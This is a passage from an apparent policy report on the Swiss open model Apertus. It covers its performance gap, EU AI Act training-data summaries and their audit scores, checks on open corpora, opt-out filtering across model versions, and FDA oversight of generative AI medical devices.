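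Artificialy, the company behind the Ticino work, often prefers Apertus for translation but finds it weaker than other open-weight models at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out several steps on its own. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimated that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch. This is one practitioner's judgement, but the benchmarks make it believable. Llama 3.1 70B scored over ten points higher than Apertus on MMLU, though it was already more than a year old when Apertus appeared and had not been the best American model of its time.

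The digital agency Liip has the most detailed figures from daily use. It runs a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich, with one version on Apertus and another on a commercial OpenAI model. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports that automatic scoring rated 40% of answers as good with the first Apertus and 59% with version 1.5. The OpenAI version rose from 70% to 87% when Liip upgraded it to GPT-5.6 Luna. On faithfulness, which measures how closely an answer sticks to the documents supplied, Apertus scored 0.56 and Luna 0.84.

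Much of this difference may come from the software around the models. Liip gave Apertus half as much source text per question, because its tokens cost about four times as much, and used a different program to find the documents. When asked who Zurich's mayor was, the Apertus version replied that the documents did not contain the name, while the first Apertus had named the previous mayor. Liip scored the refusal lower, though many city officials would prefer it. Liip had still not used Apertus in work for clients.

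### Why Apertus lags

People who work with Apertus tend to attribute its weaker performance to the data. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that a truly open developer has to do without some data and that this affects performance. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy spoke of a "slight quality gap" for the same reason. The measured performance loss from respecting opt-outs is consistent with a slight gap but far too small to explain a lag of two years. Other data choices may contribute, such as the strict licence rules for post-training data. The large share of non-English text probably also lowers scores on English tests, but that choice has nothing to do with compliance.

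Comparing the two sizes of Apertus also gives evidence against the data explanation. On MMLU, the 8-billion base model scored 61.6%, less than two points behind Llama 3.1 8B. Moving to 70 billion parameters added 12.5 points for Llama but only 3.6 for Apertus, although both Apertus models were trained on essentially the same filtered corpus. Xu and colleagues later found a likely reason. When they continued training the larger model, doubling its peak learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, gave better results, and they concluded that the original value was "likely too small". The data explanation could still hold if large models have more room for the facts in the removed text, but nobody has tested that at this size.

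Post-training accounts for part of the lag. Hernández-Cano and colleagues noted that most of their rivals had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for correct answers, and that Apertus had not. Reinforcement learning helps most in mathematics and coding, where Apertus was weakest, and the team added it for version 1.5. A further step that trains the model to prefer better answers raised the 70-billion-parameter model's average on the team's development tests from 55.3% to 61.2% and cut the share of degenerate outputs from 10.6% to 3.3%. The data policy stayed the same throughout. But post-training can't explain the ten-point gap on MMLU, because that gap existed between the base models.

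A shortage of computing power limited the work around Apertus's main training run, though the run itself covered about as many tokens as Llama 3.1's. The team gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 only half of the additional training it had planned, to free machines for the next model. Fan and colleagues used small models because an academic budget allowed nothing larger.

Staff and experience are the hardest cause to isolate, though one incident hints that they matter. The developers left a final training stage out of the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 because it made the model worse at mathematics. After the release, they traced the problem to inconsistent tokenizer settings, which had made two training stages divide text into tokens differently. With more engineers or more time, they might have caught the error, but companies with large teams also make such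 mistakes.

Since the project publishes its intermediate models and training code, outsiders as well as its own developers could run experiments that separate these causes.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed text | Continue two copies of the 70-billion base model, one with the opted-out text restored | The copy with restored text closes much of the gap in factual knowledge |
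| Post-training | Apply the same post-training recipe to the Apertus and OLMo 2 base models | The two models score about the same afterwards |
| Computing power | Give the 70-billion version of Apertus 1.5 the other half of its planned training | Scores keep rising on the same mixture of data |
| Staff and experience | Have a more experienced team train a model on the same corpus with the same computing budget | The new model clearly beats Apertus |

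For the experiment on removed text, training both copies of the model on 100 billion tokens each would take only about 1.3% of the computation of the original 70-billion-parameter run. The experiment would have to use opted-out text, but ETH Zurich or EPFL could probably run it under the research exceptions in Swiss and EU copyright law, provided they kept the copy trained on the restored text for research and did not release it.

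## Publishing the training summary and letting outsiders check it

Outsiders can run such experiments only because Apertus's developers publish their data, code and intermediate models. EU law requires far less. Under point (d) of Article 53, a provider must publish a summary of the training content using the European Commission's template. For most models, this summary is the only detailed account of the training data the public will see.

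### The Commission's form, part by part

The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) sets out what a provider has to disclose. The Commission wrote in its explanatory notice that the summary should help parties with legitimate interests exercise their rights. These parties include rightholders, people whose personal data may be in the corpus, researchers, and companies that build on the model.

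| Part | What the provider discloses | Who can use it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Name and contact, model versions, any model it builds on, date of release in the EU | Anyone with a complaint can see where to send it and look up the earlier model's summary |
| Sizes and modalities | One of three size ranges each for text, images, audio and video; languages; latest collection date | A company can judge whether the model suits its language; an author can rule out works published after the date |
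| Public datasets | Name and link for each dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind | A rightholder can download the dataset and search it |
| Private datasets | Whether rightholders have sold licences; names of other private datasets only if already public | An author can ask their publisher whether it sold a licence |
| Crawled sites | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (for small firms, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer) | A site owner can look for their domain and check server logs for the crawler |
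| User and synthetic data | Whether users' prompts or other data went into training; which AI models generated training text | Users can see whether their conversations may be in the data; companies can check other models' licence terms |
| Opt-outs and illegal content | Which opt-out signals the provider obeyed; how it removed illegal material | An owner can see whether the provider looked for the signal they used |

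The summary must cover every stage of training, but not the documents a chatbot retrieves while answering. The publisher in *Like Company* therefore could not use a summary to find out whether Google's chatbot retrieves its articles.

The Commission asks for little detail about licensed data because the rightholders who signed the contracts already know about them. To protect trade secrets, it also lets developers report the size of their training data in very broad ranges. All models trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text fall into the same range, so outsiders can't work out how much of that text was news or fiction.

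The list of domains covers only sites that the provider crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. A provider that used a snapshot of Common Crawl names only the snapshot. If it then filtered the pages by a secret method, a newspaper can find out that its articles were in the snapshot, but not whether the filter removed them. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightholders on request whether they used a domain missing from the list.

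The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and ask for corrections. It will not check whether a particular work was in the training data, so an author who suspects this has to turn to mediation or the courts.

### What Apertus 1.5's developers disclosed

The Swiss National AI Institute published a summary for Apertus 1.5 dated 17 July 2026. It names 18 large datasets, six each for text, audio and images, and gives their licences. A podcaster can see that one of the audio datasets, GigaSpeech, contains recordings from podcasts and YouTube, and can search it for their own programme. A photographer can see that the developers used a set of 12 million images from LAION, the association that Robert Kneschke sued. The developers mention robots.txt filtering in the entry for MINT-1T but not in the one for the LAION images, so the photographer could ask whether they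 filtered those too.

The answer on opt-outs is detailed enough to expose a weakness in the filter. The developers reused their January 2025 robots.txt files for version 1.5, but their pretraining data run up to 28 April 2026. The owner of a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in March 2025 can work out that the filter missed the block. The newspaper's later articles are absent from the data only if the crawler that collected the data obeyed the block.

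Other answers are incomplete or doubtful. The Commission asks whether the model is a modification of one already on the EU market, and the developers answered "N/A", although Xu and colleagues trained Apertus 1.5 by continuing from the version 1 weights. The developers could argue that the question concerns other companies' models, since the Commission's notice deals separately with providers that train their own model further. That would be reasonable if the new summary covered all the old data, but it covers the old data only in part. The stated size of 17 trillion tokens includes the 15 trillion from version 1, and matches the total that Swiss AI gives for the 70-billion-parameter model (the smaller one trained on 19 trillion). But the list of large datasets leaves out FineWeb-Edu, one of version 1's main English sources. Readers who do not know the model's history could easily conclude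 that it was not trained on that dataset. A link to the version 1 summary would have prevented this.

The developers also ticked "yes" when asked whether they had used crawlers, but gave no crawler name, dates or domains. They ran no crawler for version 1, and the question excludes datasets that others compiled. They may have misread the question, or they may have collected new data without describing it. They ticked "yes" for synthetic data too, but did not name the model that generated it. The name matters because that model's licence can bind anyone who distributes the new model, as with EngGPT2.

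Two of the developers' statements conflict with other evidence. They say they exclude datasets under share-alike licences, but they list the People's Speech dataset as "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY". For two other mixed datasets they explain that they used only the parts with suitable licences, so they may have done the same here without saying so. They also write that the Goldfish loss breaks "any verbatim memorization" of passages longer than about 50 tokens, but they found exceptions in their own test of version 1.

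The release date is also unclear. A provider must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market. The summary is dated 17 July and lists 14 July as that day, but CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre, announced the release on 24 July. The developers may have published on time or slightly late, depending on which date counts.

### How auditors graded the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) is the fullest outside assessment, by two researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and one at Mozilla. They divided the Commission's form into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives a contact and whether the links work. They score a summary 0, 0.5 or 1 on each check and multiply that score by a weight from 1 to 25, which reflects their own judgement of the item's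 importance (AI Accountability Lab, *Methodology*, 2026).

Some checks count towards *transparency*, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The others count towards *usefulness*, which covers whether people can find and understand the information. The final score is the points earned as a percentage of the maximum for the checks that apply.

The auditors assume that a provider's answers are true unless something in the summary contradicts them, so they grade the document without checking the data behind it. They recorded Apertus 1.5 as a new model and gave it 100% for the part on data processing, which includes the exaggerated claim about memorisation. They also gave it full marks for synthetic data, where they treated usefulness as not applicable, as if the developers had answered "no". The copy in the lab's own archive has "yes" ticked, so this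 looks like an oversight.

A single answer can change a grade considerably. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation from 5 August, gave the summary 54% for transparency (C) and 61% for usefulness (C+), mainly because crawler details were missing. The auditors have 46 checks for the crawler part, and most would not have applied if the developers had ticked "no". A plain average of the eight parts would have given 83% for transparency (B+), so the scores for individual parts are more informative than the overall grade.

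By early December the lab had raised the scores to 86% and 96%, and its scores for the crawler part from almost nothing to 80% and 100% (AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*). The developers probably added the missing details after July, but the lab does not explain the change.

The number of summaries has also grown quickly. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, published in December 2025, Open Future criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral for publishing no meaningful summaries for their newest models. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft. The summary for the first Apertus model scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running index, now lists 80 summaries, of which the lab has graded 64. It also lists 46 models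 that appear to need a summary but don't have one that the lab could find, including 14 from Google and six from Anthropic.

Both counts are approximate. The list of missing summaries is preliminary, and a provider may have published one somewhere the lab did not look. Some of the 80 are for old models, such as Microsoft's Phi-1, which do not need a summary until August 2027.

The table shows some of the lab's scores, in per cent, from early December 2026. The last two columns are usefulness scores for the parts that matter most to a rightholder.

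| Model | Released openly | Transparency | Usefulness | Public datasets | Crawled sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1 | Data, code and weights | 90 | 97 | 100 | Not applicable |
| Apertus 1.5 | Data, code and weights | 86 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| SmolLM3 | Data, code and weights | 81 | 85 | 100 | Not applicable |
| Gemma 4 | Weights | 61 | 53 | 0 | 39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Weights | 54 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
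| GPT-6 Astra | Nothing | 66 | 47 | 7 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nothing | 60 | 53 | 0 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Nothing | 57 | 48 | 44 | 24 |

No graded model from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta scored above C+, and releasing the weights makes little difference. A developer can keep its data private and still write a useful summary. Adobe's image generator Firefly scores 82% for usefulness, and Bria 3.2, an image model trained only on licensed data, scores 95%. Bria had an easier task because the Commission asks for little information about licensed data. Developers of fully open models also have an advantage because they have already published most of what the form requires.

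The auditors count optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward providers that volunteer information, so a low score does not prove that a provider has broken the law. But a newspaper that wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra's training data included its articles will learn very little from a summary that scores 7% for the usefulness of its dataset information.

The summaries can also be hard to find. Apertus 1.5's was in a Hugging Face repository that asks visitors for contact details, although the developers also put a copy on GitHub. The AI Accountability Lab's *Recommendations* (2026) include a central portal for all summaries, run by the AI Office. The lab also wants the form to ask whether a model is new or modified, which would be harder to answer with "N/A". If the model is modified, the form would also ask for a link to the original model's summary.

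### Searching the corpus and rerunning the filters

Readers of a summary have to trust the provider, but they can examine a fully open model's training data themselves. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) built a full-text search index covering 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens behind the first Apertus. The largest comparable index until then covered 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for the open model OLMo 2 and could find only exact matches. The Apertus index also finds near matches and can combine search terms. The researchers built it to look for slurs and information about chemical weapons, but a publisher could also use it to find copies of its articles on other sites, since the opt-out filter misses such copies.

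A search that finds nothing does not prove that a text was absent. For languages outside the 20 largest, the researchers indexed only a random third of the main multilingual dataset. A poem that appears on three pages in one of those languages has about a 30% chance (0.67^3) of being missing from the index. The work was part of the Apertus project's own transparency effort, so it is not an independent check.

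Outsiders could build their own index because the code is public, but they would need a lot of computing power. The researchers expected their storage to handle at most about 10,000 documents per second, so indexing the roughly 5 billion documents in FineWeb-2 would take nearly six days. A university computing centre could manage this, but a local newspaper would need someone else to host the search.

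Outsiders can also rerun the filters. The developers have published the robots.txt files they collected and the lists of domains they blocked, both of which the European Open Source AI Index links to. An outside group could check the opt-out and personal data filters in this way:

1. Apply the project's list of AI crawlers to the saved robots.txt files, and compare the result with the published list of blocked domains.
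2. Search the filtered datasets for pages from those domains. Any page that the files closed to AI crawlers is an error.
3. Search the same datasets for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers in standard form. Apart from the exempt code and mathematics, there should be none.

This would show whether the filters did what the developers intended, but not how many names or medical details remain. No group outside the project appears to have published even the simpler check, although the data have been available for over a year.

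Outsiders also need evidence that the developers trained the model on the corpus they published. According to Swisscom (2025), a partner in the project, the team also released intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An outside group could start from one checkpoint, train on the published data that came next, and compare the result with the following checkpoint. Small differences are normal because large computers do not repeat calculations exactly, but a large difference would suggest that the developers used different data or settings. Repeating 100 billion tokens would take about 0.7% of the original computation. Outsiders cannot run this check on a closed company's model, though the Commission could use its power to demand documents and access.

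Openness indices are a quicker guide, but a model can do well on them even if its developers had no right to use some of the data. The European Open Source AI Index, supported by the Dutch Research Council, assesses models on 14 criteria, including the availability of training data, weights and code. Its September 2025 entry for the first Apertus records all three as available. Another criterion is whether open-source licences cover the whole project, "including all data sources". The entry cites only the Apache 2.0 licence, which covers the model, and most of the web pages in the training corpus have no open licence.

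### The claim to be compliant

At the launch in September 2025, Swisscom wrote that the team had developed Apertus "with due consideration to" Swiss data protection and copyright law and the transparency duties in the AI Act. The project's website made a stronger claim in June 2026, when the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* advertised the model as "Compliant at Scale" and "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements". By November, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* had a section headed "Responsible at Scale" that no longer mentioned the Act. It described the same safeguards as techniques to respect opt-outs, remove personal data and prevent memorisation. The team also replaced "data compliance" with "data responsibility" in the abstract of its paper. It has not publicly explained these changes.

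The developers confirm in the summary for Apertus 1.5 that they have not signed the Code of Practice either, and again give no reason. They publish their own document called a code of practice, so a hurried reader could think they had signed. Because they have not signed, they have to convince the Commission that their own measures are adequate.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched millions of descriptions, discussions and change notes on Hugging Face and found just over 1,500 that mentioned the AI Act. Statements about compliance mostly concerned who was responsible and seldom explained how the developer had complied. Apertus's developers explain their methods in far more detail, so others can dispute them.

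No one can yet certify that a foundation model complies with the law. The AI Act does not create certificates for these models. It would presume that providers comply if they followed an official European standard, but no such standard exists yet for the duties in Article 53. The AI Office can judge a summary or a copyright policy, but data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and the courts decide whether a developer infringed copyright. A certifier would also need settled rules, and both the scope of Article 4 and the list of opt-out protocols are still unsettled. Even with settled rules, the certifier would have to know the legal status of billions of documents.

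No one can therefore establish the SATW article's claim that Apertus is the only fully compatible model. The word "only" is also doubtful, since the company PleIAs has published a summary for its own models that scores higher than either version of Apertus. Developers can still make narrower claims that others can test. For example, the Apertus team could state that its corpus contains no page blocked to a listed AI crawler by the robots.txt files it collected in January 2025, and anyone with enough storage could look for a counterexample.

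## Updating the model and supplying it for medical devices

If the Apertus developers claimed that version 1's corpus contains no page closed to the listed crawlers in January 2025, the claim could remain true but would become less useful to website owners over time. Owners add new blocks, compilers publish new versions of their datasets, and courts and standards bodies change what counts as an opt-out. An unchanged filter can therefore go out of date. This matters most when training continues, because the developers then copy the text again, possibly after its owner has objected.

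### Apertus 1.5 and the list from January 2025

Public AI, Apertus's international distributor, reports in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that the developers made Apertus 1.5 by continuing to train version 1, adding 2 trillion tokens for the larger model and 4 trillion for the smaller one. They filtered the new data with the robots.txt files they had collected for version 1, which were 15 months older than the newest data.

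The Swiss National AI Institute names six datasets, including FineWeb-2, that the developers used for both versions with the same filtering, so the model may have trained on some of the same pages twice. Other sources were new, including a selection from Common Crawl made by Nvidia and a collection of educational PDFs. The list of checked websites came from a ranking of FineWeb and FineWeb-2, so it could miss sites that are prominent only in the new sources.

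The old files could also let in new articles from any newspaper that blocked GPTBot after January 2025 but not Common Crawl's crawler, as many sites do.

The developers could argue that Article 4 of the copyright directive sets no date for checking opt-outs, and that using one list kept the two versions consistent. Cost is very unlikely to have stopped them from checking again, since a program that fetches 100 small files per second would get through two million robots.txt files in under six hours.

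### What a change-control step would have asked

If the Apertus project had treated version 1.5 as a change to an approved design, as a device maker would under change control, a reviewer could have considered questions like these before training started.

| Question | What the developers have disclosed | What a reviewer could have required |
|---|---|---|
| Does the opt-out requirement still give the right date? | They used the January 2025 files again | Fetch the files again shortly before training |
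| Does the list cover the new sources? | They kept images from sites that were not on it | Rank the websites in the new datasets and add the missing ones |
| Has the filter code changed? | They made "slight overhauls", mainly technical | Repeat the earlier tests on the output of the full run |
| Do new kinds of data need new filters? | They added images and audio, and reused the personal data filter | Write a separate requirement for faces and voices |

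The third question matters because most of the software defects behind the device recalls of the 1990s came from changes made after release. The fourth is the hardest to answer because the personal data filter searches only text, so it can't detect a speaker's voice in a podcast. The team would have had to decide whether voices need protection and write down why.

A reviewer might still have accepted the old list, for example because a supercomputer was available only for a few weeks. The record would then contain the reason and the reviewer's name. The Swiss National AI Institute gives no reason in its summary.

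### What a fresh list can repair

A new opt-out list affects only the text that the model has yet to train on. The additional training used 2 trillion of the larger model's 17 trillion training tokens (12%) and 4 trillion of the smaller model's 19 trillion (21%). If the owners of 1% of the text had opted out since January 2025, a new list would have kept 20 billion of their tokens out of the larger model's additional training, but about 150 billion would already have been used to train version 1.

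Going back to an earlier checkpoint rarely helps. If a magazine has 412 articles in the corpus and the training order is random, the first article appears on average after 1/413 of the run, or about 0.24%. A checkpoint saved before then has had almost no training, so the developers would have to repeat nearly the whole run. For the larger model, that means training on 17 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, or 8.5 times the computation.

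A cheaper policy is to refresh the list before every run and train from scratch only for major versions. Public AI expects Apertus 2 "in months, not years". If the developers train it from scratch on a newly filtered corpus, opt-outs made since January 2025 will take full effect. They also need to collect the new list as late as possible. A list from April 2026 would lack the refusals that the e-commerce platform Shoptet added for its shops in August and September, and the training opt-out that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to honour in October.

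Swiss AI advises users to switch to new weights every six months. This is easy for someone who uses Apertus to translate letters, but a medical device maker has tested one particular version and can't replace it without finding out what else has changed. Besides updated data filters, Apertus 1.5 added image and audio input, an optional reasoning mode and a context window four times as long. A maker that wanted only the new filters would have had to take the other changes too.

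### Approving changes in advance

US device makers normally need a new FDA submission before they make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan spares them some of these submissions. The maker describes certain future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make them later without asking again. The plan has three parts, which might look like this for an imaginary program that reads nurses' notes and warns of possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection:

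- **Description of modifications.** The maker may replace its Apertus version with a later one of the same size. It may not switch on image input or give the program a new purpose.
- **Modification protocol.** The maker runs the new version on 3,000 past notes that doctors have labelled. It installs the version only if it misses no more sepsis cases than the current one and raises at most 5% more false alarms. Otherwise it keeps the current version.
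- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits, such as new filters that reflect erasure requests, against the risk of new mistakes, and explains how the tests control that risk.

One of the first such plans was for Caption Guidance, software that helps users capture usable ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020, with a plan covering future modifications. Congress did not write such plans into law until December 2022. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats the early plans as an example of how the FDA's AI policy has often developed case by case before formal guidance.

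A plan cannot remove the delay. Suppose the maker of the sepsis program needs four months to test each new Apertus version, and a new version comes out every six months. Someone whose erasure request arrives just after a release may wait six months for the next version and four more before the hospital's software uses it.

A pretraining team could write a similar plan for itself. The plan would require a fresh opt-out list for each new training run, set the tests that the filtered data must pass, and specify which changes, such as adding audio, need a new review. It would not have a regulator's approval, but anyone could later check whether the team had followed it.

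### Building a device on someone else's model

The plan for the sepsis program works because the maker has its own copy of the weights and decides when to change them. A maker that uses a model on the supplier's servers may not know that the model has changed. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that generative AI devices can give different outputs to similar prompts and can also change when the underlying model is updated.

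| How the maker gets the model | Who decides when it changes | What the maker can learn about the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's servers | The developer, unless a contract fixes the version | The public summary, and whatever the contract provides |
| As open weights | The maker | The public summary |
| As a fully open model | The maker | The corpus itself, or the means to rebuild it |

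The Norwegian health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, warns that device makers often have limited access to information about a third-party model's architecture, training methods and datasets, which makes it hard to ensure quality and safety. It gives the example of a tool that summarises a conversation between a patient and a clinician and inserts a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. The device maker is responsible for that mistake, even if it comes from training data the maker has never seen.

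Testing can compensate for some of this. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, describes a proposal to rerun a device's performance test every night so that the maker notices if a cloud supplier has changed the model. Suppose the test has 500 notes and the device normally gets 10 wrong. If an update doubled the error rate, the device would get about 20 wrong, which the maker would probably notice. But if an update introduced a dangerous mistake that affects one note in 10,000, the chance of it appearing in a given night's test would be only about 5%. It is better for the maker to know about updates beforehand, which is why the consultancy tells companies to negotiate a fixed version and notice of changes with their supplier.

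### Devices that already use foundation models

The FDA has already cleared devices built on foundation models. In early 2025 it cleared a program from the Israeli company Aidoc that flags CT scans with suspected rib fractures. Aidoc trained the program's foundation model itself, so the company controls both the data and the updates.

UpDoc's device, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, is closer to the generative models that the public knows. Innolitics describes the device's large language model function as narrow and supervised by clinicians. The model converses with the user, while clinical decisions follow a fixed protocol that gives the same result every time. A new version of the model could misinterpret what a patient reports, but it could not add a treatment rule. This design limits how much the device depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

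After the FDA's August 2026 paper, the trade publication MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. UpDoc's device is a counterexample if cleared devices count as being on the market. The statement could still be true of devices on sale, because a company does not have to sell a device that the FDA has cleared.

### The FDA's questions of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency stressed that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

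The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without a doctor is high risk. The maker would test the device on clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and other skills, then confirm its performance with patient data or in clinical settings. According to Innolitics, the FDA wants to evaluate the final device as users will encounter it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". A good benchmark score for GPT-6 Astra or Apertus would therefore not count as evidence that a product built on it is safe.

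Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering a range of controls for changes to these devices. Makers would only have to document some changes in their own quality systems, while others would need authorisation first. Predetermined change control plans could be an intermediate option. The FDA also asks how makers should detect and evaluate updates to a third-party model, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

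The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells the kind of testing that would replace studies before launch, strongly favours this trade. It argues that such studies test a single frozen version, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Its argument does not address the patients who use the device before monitoring finds a fault. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a post by a device regulation expert on a law firm's blog, adds that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice.

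Lenz also finds that the FDA does not discuss in the proposals how to write design inputs for a device whose answers vary, even though a test's pass criteria should come from those inputs. The quality rules also call for repeating verification after a design change, but a generative device may drift without any identifiable change.

### A confidential file on the model

To deal with the device maker's lack of information, the FDA proposes a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A model developer would send the agency information about its model in confidence. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its application, and the FDA's reviewers would read it when they assess the device. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer at the firm, compares this to drug capsules.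 A capsule manufacturer may want to keep its ingredients secret from the drug company, but the FDA has to know them to assess the drug.

The comparison also shows a limit of the proposal, which is that the file goes to the regulator and the device maker may never see what is in it. If a gap in the training data makes the model unreliable for children's doses, for example, an FDA reviewer might spot it, but the maker would have designed and tested the product without knowing. By contrast, point (b) of the AI Act's Article 53 usually requires the developer to directly inform the companies that build on its model.

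Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file would not authorise the model for any device use, and that device makers would still have to show that their devices are safe and effective.

The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks developers could use their disclosures to attract device makers as customers. That might persuade a small developer that specialises in medicine, but a large one has many other customers and could ignore the proposal. A device maker that had already built its product on the large developer's model would then have little information about the training data to give the reviewer.

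### Who should answer for the model

By October 2026 the FDA had received more than 500 comments offering widely varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. An earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices drew just over 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive.

Device makers have generally wanted to keep the existing rules. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, the device industry's main lobby group, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. In the later consultation on monitoring, industry groups again favoured existing controls (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). Keeping the existing rules would leave model developers outside the quality system regulation, which applies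 to makers of finished devices and exempts those who make only components.

That exemption is reasonable because a developer that supplies the same model to banks, schools and hospitals can't write design inputs for every product, and it might respond to a medical quality regime by forbidding medical use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) takes a compatible position on testing. The Chamber asks the FDA to assess how a device performs specific tasks in its intended use, rather than judge general "competency", and to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. Its members include device manufacturers, model providers and healthcare systems, so it represents companies on both sides of any dispute over who should be responsible.

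*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is mainly about whether the maker or the clinician should be responsible. But a device maker could make the same argument about the developer that supplies its model, since only that developer can examine or correct a closed training corpus.

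Narrower duties would address much of this concern without putting model developers under the full quality regulation. Developers could be required to announce updates in advance, keep old versions available while device makers test new ones, and give device makers a record of where the training data came from. The first two duties would cost relatively little, and developers of open-weight models already largely meet the second by leaving old versions online. The third would be harder for companies that treat their data as a trade secret.

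### MeditronFO and public records

Device makers can avoid some of the secrecy by choosing a model whose records are public. EPFL built its first Meditron models, published in 2023, by further training Meta's Llama 2 on medical literature. Anyone could read about the medical text, but not examine the much larger corpus Meta had used to train Llama 2. MeditronFO, EPFL's fully open framework for clinical language models, is meant to close that gap by making the data and code public along with the weights. A device maker can inspect such a model without a confidential file or the developer's permission.

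An open training corpus helps with testing. Innolitics warns that a model's huge training set can include a public benchmark, so that the model has already been trained on the questions. A maker that builds on a closed model can only guess whether this has happened. With an open corpus, it can search for its test cases, remove any it finds from the test set and report results on the rest.

Open records can still leave out much of what a regulator wants. Innolitics lists the information the FDA suggests including in a master file. The table compares this list with what the Apertus developers provide for version 1.5, a general model with no specifically medical purpose.

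| Information the FDA suggests | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Published |
| Origin of the training data | Named datasets and public code, though some version 1.5 code was still to come in July 2026 |
| Known failures in healthcare | A general warning that answers may be wrong |
| Benchmark results for different groups | General tests of bias, rather than results by patient group |
| Guardrails | Published principles for the model's behaviour, but no output filter |
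| Commitment to announce updates | At least two releases a year, but no promise to notify each user |
| Availability of audit logs | Depends on who runs the model |

A clinical framework can fill in more of the healthcare rows than a general model. Openness alone can't fill in the row on updates, because someone has to tell the device maker when a version has a fault. Swiss AI asks people who download Apertus 1.5 for an email address and username, which would let it contact them.

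A product built on MeditronFO would have to meet the same standard as one built on a closed model. The maker would need design controls for its own software, a stated intended use, and evidence that the finished device works for that use. To get that evidence, the FDA's paper suggests testing the device on old patient records or running it in a hospital with its outputs hidden from staff. Riskier uses might need a prospective study. The people who grade the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the model developer, so EPFL's researchers could not grade a device built on their own model.

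The device maker also has to manage a supplier that has few obligations to it. Apertus is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the model "as is", without warranties. A maker that relies only on public records therefore has to watch for new releases, read the changes and decide whether they affect its patients, unless it contracts someone else to do this work.
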